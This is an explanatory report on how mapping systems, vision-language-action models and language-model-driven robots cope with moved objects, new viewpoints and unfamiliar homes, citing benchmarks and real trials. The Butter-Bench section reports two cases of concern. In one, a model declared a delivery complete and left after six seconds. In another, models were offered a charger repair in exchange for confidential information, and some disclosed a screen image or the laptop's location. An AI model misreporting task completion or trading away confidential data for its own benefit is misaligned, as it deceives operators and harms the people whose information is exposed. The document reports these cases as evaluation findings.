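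The two best strategies held 500 features per map and replaced only 5% of them after each run. Their best settings penalised a feature only when the software matched it to the wrong thing, not when the software failed to find it. This is the opposite of the persistence filter's rule. Ignoring failed detections makes sense for landmarks that will be visible again in the morning, but a vacuum that did this after its dock was moved would keep returning to the old place indefinitely. A robot therefore needs some information about why it failed to detect something to determine how much to change its map.

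The cyclic strategy performed best in the replay, but it never steered the robot during the three months. The experiment therefore measured how well the strategy aligns images, not how often the robot would have completed the path using it.

### Looking again before driving on

In the experiments so far, the robot updated its map only from whatever it happened to pass. Two experiments from 2026 connected the map to the robot's movements. Both used a robot arm that could swing a camera around a wheeled base, and both gave every mapped object a score for how likely it was to be unchanged.

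Du, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Hierarchical-Task MPC for Sequential Mobile Manipulation in Unstructured Semi-Static Environments*, sent a robot on a round trip and rearranged the obstacles behind it before it turned back. A comparison map, which takes in new measurements but assumes a static world, kept traces of boxes that were no longer there, because the robot hadn't observed enough of the space they used to fill. The robot therefore planned a longer route around these traces. With their method, a few contradictory measurements lowered the score of a whole box, and the software removed it all at once, so the robot could take a shorter route.

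Qian, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators*, went further and let the software choose where to point the arm's camera. The software estimates how much each of several possible views would reduce the map's uncertainty, giving more weight to places near the planned path. If the robot hasn't observed an object for a long time, the software gradually lowers that object's score, so the object becomes worth checking again. The base has priority over the camera, so the arm can move the camera only in ways that don't interfere with driving.

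The researchers simulated a corridor between two rows of boxes, then shifted the left row before the robot's second lap and the right row before its third. The camera turned mostly to the left on the second lap and to the right on the third, although the robot drove nearly the same path each time. The score for one box on the left dropped far enough for the software to map the box again in its new place. The score for one on the right also dropped, but not far enough to trigger remapping.

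The researchers then moved a large shelf in a real office between four visits. They gave the robot the same waypoints each time and let it keep its map from one visit to the next. On the first and third visits, the shelf stood close to a table and the robot drove around the outside. On the second and fourth, the shelf stood further away and the robot drove through the gap between them. The robot detected the change, corrected its map and chose a different route without being told that the shelf had moved. The vacuum with the moved dock did not adapt in this way. However, the researchers tested only one shelf in one room and did not compare the method with any other, so the experiment shows that the approach can work, but not how often it does.

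### Good maps and finished jobs

Du and colleagues observe that researchers have rarely tested such mapping methods on real robots that act on the maps. HiPer's tests are typical in this respect. Every method received the same recorded observations, and the researchers supplied the correct outline of each object. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant that wrong beliefs had no consequences. On a working robot, beliefs also determine what the robot observes next. If it wrongly deletes its dock from the map and stops going there, it may never make the observation that would correct the mistake.

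A separate test by Qian and colleagues shows that a robot can crash even when nearly everything its map marks as occupied is correct, because the map may miss many obstacles. The robot drove three laps in each of three real settings, starting with an empty map. In a course with L-shaped walls, a camera fixed to point forwards produced a map in which 97.6% of the space marked as occupied was correct. But the map covered only 30.6% of the real obstacles, and the robot collided on all three attempts. With the new method, only 71.4% of the space marked as occupied was correct, but the map covered 73.0% of the obstacles and the robot completed every lap.

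The new method succeeded on all nine laps. Pointing the camera at the path ahead succeeded on six, and the other three methods succeeded on three each. Nothing moved during these laps, so they show that the robot can find obstacles it has never mapped, but not that it can correct an outdated map.

Du and colleagues pushed boxes in front of a robot driving at up to one metre per second. The robot avoided a collision in 13 of 15 trials with two boxes and 9 of 15 with five. They attributed all the collisions to delays and gaps in the map. Their system took about half a second to turn a camera image into a movement, during which the robot could travel half a metre. The experiment tests how quickly the robot reacts more than it tests its memory, since the boxes appeared while the robot was approaching.

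None of these experiments directly tested whether a robot could find a dock that had been moved, or came close to doing so, although a missed charge is the failure an owner would notice first. Such a test would take fewer resources than these experiments did. Researchers would move the dock a measured distance in a few dozen homes, leave the robots alone, and count how many were charging the next morning.

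## Simulation experiments that change one thing at a time

Moving the dock in a few dozen homes would take weeks, but in a simulator it takes seconds. Researchers can move an object, run the robot hundreds of times, and compare the results with runs that differ only in the object's position. The policy has trained only under the original conditions, and the difference between the two success rates is called the success drop. A drop too large to be chance must come from the one factor that changed. Chance can move a success rate of about 50% by roughly seven percentage points either way with 200 attempts, and by about 22 points with 20 attempts.

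Measuring a drop in success rate in percentage points can make a poor policy look robust, because the policy has few points to lose. If one policy falls from 90% to 45% and another from 20% to 10%, the first loses 45 points and the second only 10, but both lose half their successes. Some researchers therefore also report the drop as a share of the original success rate.

### The moved coin

Among learned agents, the closest counterpart to the moved dock comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The software can generate any number of different levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few.

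In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play this game by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that work. The only reward was ten points for reaching the coin. For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random place that the character could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

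The reward was correct, since agents earned it only by getting the coin. But "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the agents could learn a shortcut, as with the lamp beside the dock. To find out which shortcut they had learned, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it kept going right, through the wall.

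Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Both count as failures in a success rate. A vacuum that drives smoothly to its dock's old position fails in much the same way, though its dock may be out of range of its sensors. The coin, in contrast, appeared on the screen as the agent ran by.

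A success rate can also hide the problem. In a later repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at going for it, and more variation helped further. A separate replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then collected coins wherever they appeared. In a maze version, however, agents looking for cheese kept heading for its usual corner until the region where it could appear during training was quite large. No fixed amount of variety is therefore always enough, and the kind of variety also matters. The original levels already had different obstacles.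 From these, the agents learned to get through any level but not what to collect there.

### Seven changes to a robot arm's task

Robot arms increasingly run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, with 50 human demonstrations of each. By 2025, several models succeeded more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing one of seven factors at a time. The table gives the success rates of two of them, π0 (the predecessor of Physical Intelligence's π0.5) and OpenVLA-OFT, and the average drop across all ten.

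| Factor changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Average drop, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 62 points |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60 points |
| Image noise, such as blur or fog | 79.4% | 76.7% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 25 points |
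| Background textures | 78.5% | 92.4% | 23 points |

Changing the camera viewpoint or the arm's starting pose hurt performance by far the most. When the camera moves, every object appears at a different place in the image, and a policy that has linked places in the image to arm movements reaches for the wrong spot. Not all of the changes were modest, though Fei and colleagues describe them that way. They turned the camera by only two to ten degrees, but moved it up to twice as far away and shifted it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees. They changed the arm's joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which would be at most about 29 degrees.

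A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot when the main camera was moved. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded 16.8% of the time. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three models succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts using the wrist camera alone. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its close-up of the object hardly changes when someone moves the main camera. Infrared docking has a similar advantage, because the beams move with the dock.

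Four of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA, and a fifth, RIPT-VLA, builds on one of those. The average drops therefore describe a few model families from 2024 and 2025, not VLAs in general.

### Moved targets and ignored instructions

The layout factor combines two changes that Fei and colleagues also tested separately, adding distracting objects to the scene and moving the object that the robot had to pick up. Five models, including π0, performed only slightly worse when objects were added but much worse when the target moved. The researchers concluded that the models had memorised where the target usually is instead of learning to recognise it. This fits the results, but a moved target also requires a different reach, so some of the failures may come from movements that the models were not trained on.

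The small drop for reworded instructions does not show that the models understood paraphrases, because on a group of tasks that involve fetching different objects, they barely used the words. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on these tasks when it was given no instruction at all. When models were told to pick up a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually fetched the original object.

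This doesn't hold for every task. In another group, all the tasks take place in the same setting and differ only in their goals, so the image can't reveal what to do. Rewording the instruction left OpenVLA-OFT with a success rate of 53.2% there, compared with 99.0% on the object-fetching tasks, so it must have been using the words to some extent. (This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' report that removing the instruction caused a significant fall only on the longest tasks.)

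A similar habit appears on physical robots. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back five centimetres. When they told it to rotate the banana, it tended to go to the banana and move it back. In four experiments of this kind, π0.5 scored 95.8% on the pairings of object and action it was trained on and 38.2% on the swapped pairings. It was trained on only 16 demonstrations of each action, so more data might have weakened the habit.

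### When two things change at once

Changes in a home often happen together. A robot that starts work in the evening may face both different lighting and a rearranged table. Fei and colleagues therefore tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each condition, and defined a measure of how the two changes combine.

Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with only the first or only the second, s₁₁ the rate with both, and S the sum of all four. If researchers ran the same number of trials under each condition and kept only the successes, a share s₁₁/S of them would involve both changes. The measure compares this share with the one expected if the two changes were unrelated among the successes:

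Δ = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] · [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S]

This simplifies to (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁)/S². It is zero if the first change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the second is present, and negative if it removes a larger fraction when the second is present.

In these trials, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 57.3% of the time with a moved camera and 39.1% with a changed starting pose. If its success rate with neither change was 97.1%, as in the main test, and the two changes acted independently, its rate with both would be 57.3 × 39.1 / 97.1 = 23.1%. The actual rate was 19.05%, which makes Δ about −0.009. A moved camera and new background textures interacted more strongly, with a success rate of 37.7% compared with the 50.6% predicted by independence. All 15 pairs of changes lowered success more than independence predicts, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of them.

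Testing one factor at a time therefore makes a model look more robust than it would be when several things differ at once. If the six changes in this experiment acted independently, all of them together would reduce OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to about 9%, and the results for pairs suggest the true figure would be lower.

### A comparison with real hardware

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment of the same type, with 28 tasks for one or two robot arms and 19 perturbations. Eleven perturbations change what the cameras record, four change the instruction, three change the size or position of objects, and one applies everything at once. The researchers ran 200 episodes for each combination of task and perturbation, or more than 100,000 per model. They compared π0.5, whose developers had already trained it on large amounts of web and robot data, with ACT,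 a much smaller network that they trained from scratch. Both models learned from 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task.

Neither model did well even before anything changed. ACT succeeded 29.2% of the time with one arm and 44.5% with two, and π0.5 only 21.2% and 12.6%. The researchers excluded tasks with an original success rate below 10% so that these wouldn't distort the average drops. Visual changes lowered ACT's success rate by about 29 points with one arm or two, but lowered π0.5's by only about eight points with one arm and ten with two. The researchers suggest that π0.5 lost less because of its earlier training and larger image network, but the two models also differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

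Changing the instruction had almost no effect on ACT, probably because it does not use instructions. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered the score of the two-armed version of π0.5 by 24.0 points, a relative drop of 63.6%, compared with 72.2% when there was no instruction. Giving it an instruction from a different task produced a relative drop of 87.8%, but this is not necessarily a fault, because a robot that followed the new instruction would also fail the original task. When the instruction is for a different task, a large drop can therefore be a better sign than a small one.

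Randomizing the objects' starting positions still lowered both models' success, especially with two arms, where ACT's fell by 40.9% and π0.5's by 51.4%. Making the object larger often helped, because a large banana, for example, is easier to scoop up than a small one.

The researchers then repeated part of the experiment on a physical arm, testing ACT on five tasks under seven conditions, with 20 trials per combination. Simulated success rates explained about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49) and were mostly too high. On the fitted line, a real success rate of 50% corresponds to a simulated rate of 58%. The relative effects of the changes matched better. After the researchers divided each success rate by the rate under unchanged conditions, the simulated and real results differed by 12.3 points on average. With only 20 trials per combination, chance could account for much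 of that difference.

This is encouraging evidence that simulated drops carry over to hardware, but only for the milder changes. The physical tests altered colours, lighting and object size, and removed the instruction. They did not move the camera or randomise object positions, so we can't tell from them whether the worst simulated failures are equally bad in reality.

### Repairing the view

A model that fails when the camera moves may have lost the ability to do the task, or it may still have the ability but receive garbled information. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*. They divide a VLA into a part that turns images into a description of where things are and a part that controls the robot's movement. They think a new camera angle distorts the description but leaves the movement part intact.

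To test this, they froze all of π0.5 and adjusted only the output of its image network. That output is a set of vectors F with 2,048 numbers each, and the adjustment rescales and shifts every number:

F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

Here γ and β also have 2,048 numbers each, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The adjustment is the same for every image, so training sets only 4,096 numbers in a model with billions. Training on one human demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint raised the success rate from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger adjustment inside the image network, with 4.7 million numbers, raised it to 90.8%. Adjusting 467 million numbers throughout the model did no better, at 90.3%.

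A correction of 4,096 numbers could hardly teach an arm 40 tasks from scratch, so the model must have kept most of its skill when the viewpoint changed. The drop in *LIBERO-Plus* is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has to relearn, though it fairly measures what happens when someone bumps the camera and nobody corrects the model. The correction requires a person to demonstrate each task again, which counts as an intervention.

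The argument also covers only changes to the image, because Li and colleagues assume in their theory that the right movements stay the same. This is true when the camera moves but not when the target does. When they pushed a block aside by hand while a physical arm was reaching for it, the arm corrected its path, but they report no success rate.

### Newer models

Robustness to the changes in *LIBERO-Plus* has improved quickly. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall score of 94.6% for a fairly small model fine-tuned only on the original, unperturbed tasks. The table compares it with older models and with a model from *PLaW-VLA* (2026) whose scores vary more across the kinds of change. The figures for OpenVLA-OFT differ slightly from those given earlier because the final benchmark leaves out variants that nearly every model solved.

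| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Image noise | Object layout | All seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 75.8% | 74.2% | 69.6% |
| PLaW-VLA | 41.5% | 73.5% | 55.2% | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| π0.5 | 78.4% | 73.6% | 89.0% | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| CogACT2 | 91.1% | 93.0% | 95.9% | 90.2% | 94.6% |

Models have improved most on the two factors they handled worst in 2025, though not every new model has. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes a model that scores 86.7% overall but still does worst on changes in camera viewpoint, which its developers attribute to too little variety in its early training data. Tsagkas and colleagues built a model that is barely affected by noise or new lighting but succeeds only 9.8% of the time when the camera is moved, because it learned to link positions in the image to arm movements for one fixed viewpoint.

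Moved objects remain the hardest problem. The high layout scores above obscure this because they mix added distractors with moved targets, and the moves preserve important relations, such as a bowl being next to a box. Liang and colleagues also tested their model on LIBERO-Pro, another variant of the same tasks, which relocates objects more freely. The model succeeded 98.9% of the time with reworded instructions and 87.7% with objects of a different colour or size, but only 32.7% with relocated objects and 33.5% when the task itself changed. These were the best results among the 12 models compared, six of which succeeded less than 5% of the time with relocated objects.

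*StellaVLA* (2026) suggests one reason. Its model receives a worked example of the task along with the instruction. The example raised the model's score by 23.5 points in tests with moved cameras but by only 0.1 in tests with changed layouts. The steps in the example still applied after the layout changed, but the positions no longer matched the scene.

Performance also suffers when many things change together. Liang and colleagues trained their model in tidy scenes from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, and then tested it with random clutter, textures, lighting, table heights and instructions. Its success rate fell from 90.4% to 74.0%, while that of Fast-WAM, another model in their comparison, fell from 77.8% to 1.9%.

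### Chosen changes and real ones

An overall score depends on how often each change appears in the test, which researchers decide. CogACT2 succeeded on 99.4% of the original tasks and 32.7% of those with moved objects. A robot with these success rates would complete 98.7% of its jobs in a home where objects were moved before one job in a hundred, but 66% if they were moved before every second job. Simulation can measure the two success rates, but not how often objects are moved in a real home.

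The factors aren't directly comparable either, because nobody can say how many degrees of camera movement equal a given change in lighting. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another model scored lowest on starting pose and camera viewpoint, but the paper warns that the categories differ in difficulty, so comparing them doesn't establish causes. Difficulty also depends on the model. Fei and colleagues graded their variants by how many of four models solved them. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) failed about 20% of the variants that all four had solved, but solved 53.3% of those that none of the four had solved.

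Scores can differ widely between studies even when they change the same factor. With a moved camera, π0.5 scores 78.4% in the comparison by Liang and colleagues, 72.0% in the one by Tsagkas and colleagues, and 48.5% in the tests by Li and colleagues, who used a different set of viewpoints.

Some of the chosen changes resemble real ones. A humanoid that walks up to a kitchen counter probably never stops in exactly the same place twice, so its view of the counter, the starting position of its arms and the position of every object within reach all shift together. The simulated tests identify this combination as dangerous but don't show how large the shifts usually are. They also start every attempt with a fresh scene, so a robot never has to deal with a cup it knocked over on the previous job. *Colosseum V2* simulates only rigid objects, so it excludes tasks such as laundry.

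Publishing a list of changes also affects what later scores mean. Developers have known the seven factors in *LIBERO-Plus* since October 2025 and can prepare their models for them. Liang and colleagues say they didn't tailor their training data to any benchmark, but about 16% of the training samples were still images with a virtual robot added at random camera angles and in random starting poses. This probably helps explain why their model copes so well with the two changes that defeated π0. Its high score is a real improvement, but its training had covered the test conditions in a general way. A test of general autonomy would need changes the developers had not anticipated.

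## Tests of physical robots in unfamiliar places

Researchers choose every change in a simulator, but a real office or a stranger's kitchen also contains changes they didn't plan, such as a colleague who has left their desk or a drawer with an awkward handle. Physical tests usually have far fewer trials than simulated ones, because people have to bring the robot in, reset the room after each attempt and watch for accidents.

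### Office errands

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a wheeled robot at Andon Labs, which builds tests for AI agents. In many robots with arms, a language model does the planning and a second network controls the movements. The researchers wanted to test only the planning, so they used a robot without arms, built on the same small iRobot base that Bilevich and colleagues used for their localisation tests.

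The robot has a tray, a camera and a LiDAR. Standard SLAM software builds its map and steers it around obstacles. At each step, the language model receives camera images and the map, then picks one action for the robot: drive a set distance, turn, go to a point on the map, take a photo, wait, send a message or dock. Docking takes a single command, so the model doesn't have to line the robot up with the charger.

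The six tasks were all parts of delivering butter to someone in the office, and each model attempted each task five times. Three people also did the tasks by remote control, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the tasks or the layout.

| Task | Humans | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
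| Work out which package holds butter | 100% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 67% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most 4 metres | 100% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
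| Average | 95% | 37% | 40% | 27% | 30% | 23% | 7% |

Some of the successes were accidental. On the way to the kitchen, the models kept choosing points in a straight line towards it, regardless of the walls. The robot sometimes got round the corner anyway after repeated failures, and Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% to this kind of luck.

Andon Labs' *LLM robots can't pass butter* describes a robot that could solve maths questions that nobody at the company could solve, but kept driving off the stairs when asked to clean the office. The robot began to avoid stairs once the researchers told the model that it was controlling a wheeled robot. Even then, the models often mistook stairs for ramps, and one robot went over the edge while moving closer to photograph the stairs.

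### The empty desk

In the third task, a person asks the robot to bring them the butter but has left the desk marked on the map. To pass, the model had to detect that the person was gone and either ask where they were or keep looking. All 30 model attempts failed, while the human operators always succeeded.

Much as in the case of the moved dock, the robot reached the right place on its map, but what it came for wasn't there. The robot could have detected this, because the software took a picture at the end of every drive and the model could send messages. Unlike a Bayes filter with a fixed map, a language model can represent the possibility that someone has moved. All six models would probably have answered yes if asked whether people sometimes leave their desks, but they didn't take this into account when the robot arrived.

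Sharrock and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the awareness to pick up on social cues. The models had also been told that everyone at the company was very busy and that they should ask questions only when necessary. This could have discouraged them from asking where the person was, though not from looking elsewhere. In the waiting task, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later.

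All six models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. One newer system, *HomeBody* (2026), can change its plan after a failed action, but neither of its demonstrated tasks involved a person who had moved.

### A robot that could not dock

While the researchers were still developing the test, the robot's battery ran low and its dock malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, was controlling the robot and kept receiving the same request to redock. Its first two replies sensibly reported that docking had timed out with the battery at 19%, and recommended that someone check the dock's power and clear any obstacles. By about the twentieth request, it was producing pages of alarmed and comic text, including a declaration of emergency, a mock therapy session for "docking anxiety" and a song about the dock to a tune from the musical *Cats*.

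A single transcript shows only that this model could produce such text after many identical requests, not how often it would. The researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but produced nothing as dramatic. The text isn't good evidence of distress, since language models can write parodies and the transcript quotes a famous film line. It probably didn't affect the outcome, because the dock was broken. A better setup would have stopped after a few failures and alerted a person.

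The incident prompted the researchers to run another test. They told models that the charger was broken and offered to repair it in return for information from a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, perhaps without recognising that it was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text but revealed where the laptop was. Each of these results also comes from a single conversation, so they show what can happen but not how often.

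### What five attempts can show

Several scores in the table are 40%, or two successes in five attempts. To find out which true success rates could plausibly produce this result, let p be the true rate and assume the attempts are independent. The probability of exactly k successes in five is

P(k) = C(5, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which two or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

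1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.053

The upper end is the rate at which two or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ + 10p²(1 − p)³ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.853

Two successes in five trials are therefore compatible with any true success rate from about 5% to 85%, so the robot might nearly always fail or usually succeed.

Combining the tasks makes the comparison a little more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 12 successes in 30 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.1 came second with 11. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained further for robots, succeeded 8 times. These differences could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for 12 in 30 runs from about 23% to 59%.

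The difference between models and people is much too large to be due to chance. If each operator did each task once, as seems likely from the score of 67%, the operators succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts, which gives a confidence interval with a lower limit of about 73%. The difference on the empty desk is also unlikely to be due to chance when the models are pooled. The models had no successes in 30 attempts, which would be unlikely if their overall success rate were above about 12%. People succeeded in all three of their attempts, which would be unlikely if their rate were below 29%. But no successes in five attempts, the result for each model, is compatible with a success rate as high as 52%.

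More attempts in the same office would narrow these intervals, but they would still describe only that office.

### New homes for π0.5

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 on two-armed wheeled robots in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. The model received only a general command, such as "put the dishes in the sink", and generated the steps itself.

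The company reports that the robots succeeded consistently, but its scores measure the share of steps completed. A robot that puts half the dishes in the sink gets about 50%, even though the task is unfinished. The robots had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard for them to open. The arm sometimes blocked the robot's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

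A second experiment tested how much the number of training homes matters. The researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms that none had trained in. Every version trained on the same number of unique examples, so adding locations increased the variety of the data but not the amount. Average scores generally rose with the number of locations. The robots also got better at picking up the object named in an instruction, though they improved more slowly on objects from categories missing from the training data.

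A model trained on data from the test rooms scored about the same as the version trained on 104 other locations. If unfamiliar rooms had still caused many failures, the model trained on the test rooms should have done clearly better, so most of the remaining failures probably came from the difficulty of the tasks. However, each task had few trials, so the models could differ moderately despite their similar averages.

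This result also depended on the model's other training data. The robots' own household recordings, about 400 hours, supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training, and the rest came from sources such as other robots and the web. Without this broader training, even a model trained on data from the test rooms did much worse.

### New tasks and a new robot

A robot can be good at familiar chores in unfamiliar homes and still be unable to do a new chore. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) tests robots on new chores. The researchers told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. After a few false starts, it completed part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then used this coaching to train a planning component that produced the steps itself, and the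 robot did the task without a person's help.

The researchers searched the training data for the source of this ability and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some data from a different type of arm. The task as a whole was therefore new, but the training data included some parts of it.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can* quotes a researcher who recalled an early air-fryer experiment with a success rate of 5%. After the team spent about half an hour improving its explanation of the task, the rate rose to 95%. The robot evidently had the necessary skills but needed expert instructions to use them reliably. An owner who gives the obvious instruction may get a success rate closer to 5%, and each round of coaching counts as an intervention.

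The model also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although it had no folding data from those arms. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports a success rate of 80%. Expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely, did equally well on their first try with those arms. The transfer of skill is impressive, but the test measures how well the model adapts to a new robot body more than to an unfamiliar place.

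Companies that use these models still adapt them to each job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announces a service that lets developers upload their own data, adjust a model to their application and run it on their robots. The company says its general models greatly reduce the data and effort this takes. Developers can have good reasons to adjust a model, because a business with one warehouse gains more from a robot that works reliably there than from one that can work anywhere.

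### Thirty rented homes

Figure ran the largest of these trials to test Helix 2.5, the model behind the four hours of video that Adcock posted in September 2026. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (新浪科技, 2026), a Chinese account of the trial and its critics, reports that humanoids attempted three chores 140 times each across 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Chore | What counted as success | Successes in 140 trials | Success rate |
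|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | Pillows in place, duvet pulled up and flat | 94 | 67% |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 | 62% |
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 | 40% |
| All three | | 237 of 420 | 56% |

A trial also counted as a failure if the robot ran out of time or a person had to step in for safety. The robots succeeded at least once in every home. When a grasp or fold went wrong, they sometimes stepped back and changed their stance, or walked round to the other side of the bed.

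Figure calls the test "zero-shot", but only the homes and the objects in them were new to the robots. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the company had trained the robots on each of the three chores in other places. An AI model and human reviewers then checked that the toys, towels and bedding in the test had not appeared in that training. The robots therefore coped with a wide range of homes while doing a very narrow range of tasks.

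Figure also tested a version of the model that skipped the first stage of training, which uses a large collection of recordings of human behaviour. That version had the same training on the chores but succeeded only about 9% of the time. Both versions faced the same conditions, so easy homes alone can't explain the difference. According to 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), the evaluation was blind, which should have kept the evaluators from favouring the newer version.

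Adcock's company expects more recordings to raise the success rate, but its evidence for this is indirect. It trained models on four amounts of human data, each twice the previous one. The error in predicting a robot's next movement fell steadily with each doubling, and the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. But how much a lower prediction error raises the success rate is unknown, because the company's success rates in the homes compare only a model trained with the human recordings and one trained without them.

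Tony Zhao, the chief executive of Sunday Robotics, a competitor of Figure, argued that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation, and pointed out that Figure's robots fail nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, another competitor developing humanoids, said the figures prove that robots trained by imitation can't generalise. That goes too far, because the rise from 9% to 56% shows that the robots carried over a good deal of what they had learned. By Ensslen's definition, a robot generalises only if it works every time in a new place, a standard most robots don't meet even in places they know.

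Success rates also depend on how a test counts successes. Sunday's own robot succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes (99.1%), but each attempt involved one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row. If the towels were independent, a 62% chance of folding all four would mean about 89% for each one, since 0.89⁴ ≈ 0.62. That is closer to Sunday's rate, but still means 11 failures per hundred, compared with about one. Under the same assumption, a 40% success rate with 14 toys would mean about 94% per toy. With the partial credit that Physical Intelligence used for π0.5, the same robot would have scored about 94% for tidying the room.

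新浪科技 reports that GPT-6 has also changed what some robot developers expect. They say that when GPT-6 is given a task it hasn't trained on, it tries something, gets feedback and corrects itself, while a conventional VLA may repeat the same movement after it fails. By that standard, Helix 2.5's 183 failures should be judged by how many the robot could have recovered from with more time, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

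### Who chooses the homes

With 420 trials, chance alone would leave an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way around Figure's 56%. But this treats the trials as independent, and there were about 14 in each home. If a bed stands in a tight corner, the robot may fail to make it every time. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per home and ρ is the correlation between the results of two trials in the same home. If ρ were 0.2, the factor would be 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6. The 420 trials would then provide only as much information as about 117 independent ones, and the uncertainty would grow to about nine points. For estimating how robots do in homes generally, a few trials in each of many homes are worth more than many trials in a few.

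Neither calculation accounts for how the homes were selected. Adcock writes that Figure itself rented them, and Physical Intelligence also chose its three test homes. If a robot succeeded 70% of the time in spacious homes and 20% in cramped ones, it would average about 62% in a test with 25 spacious homes and five cramped ones. If half of its future customers lived in cramped homes, it would average 45% in customers' homes. Renting more test homes in the same proportions would make the 62% estimate more precise but no closer to 45%.

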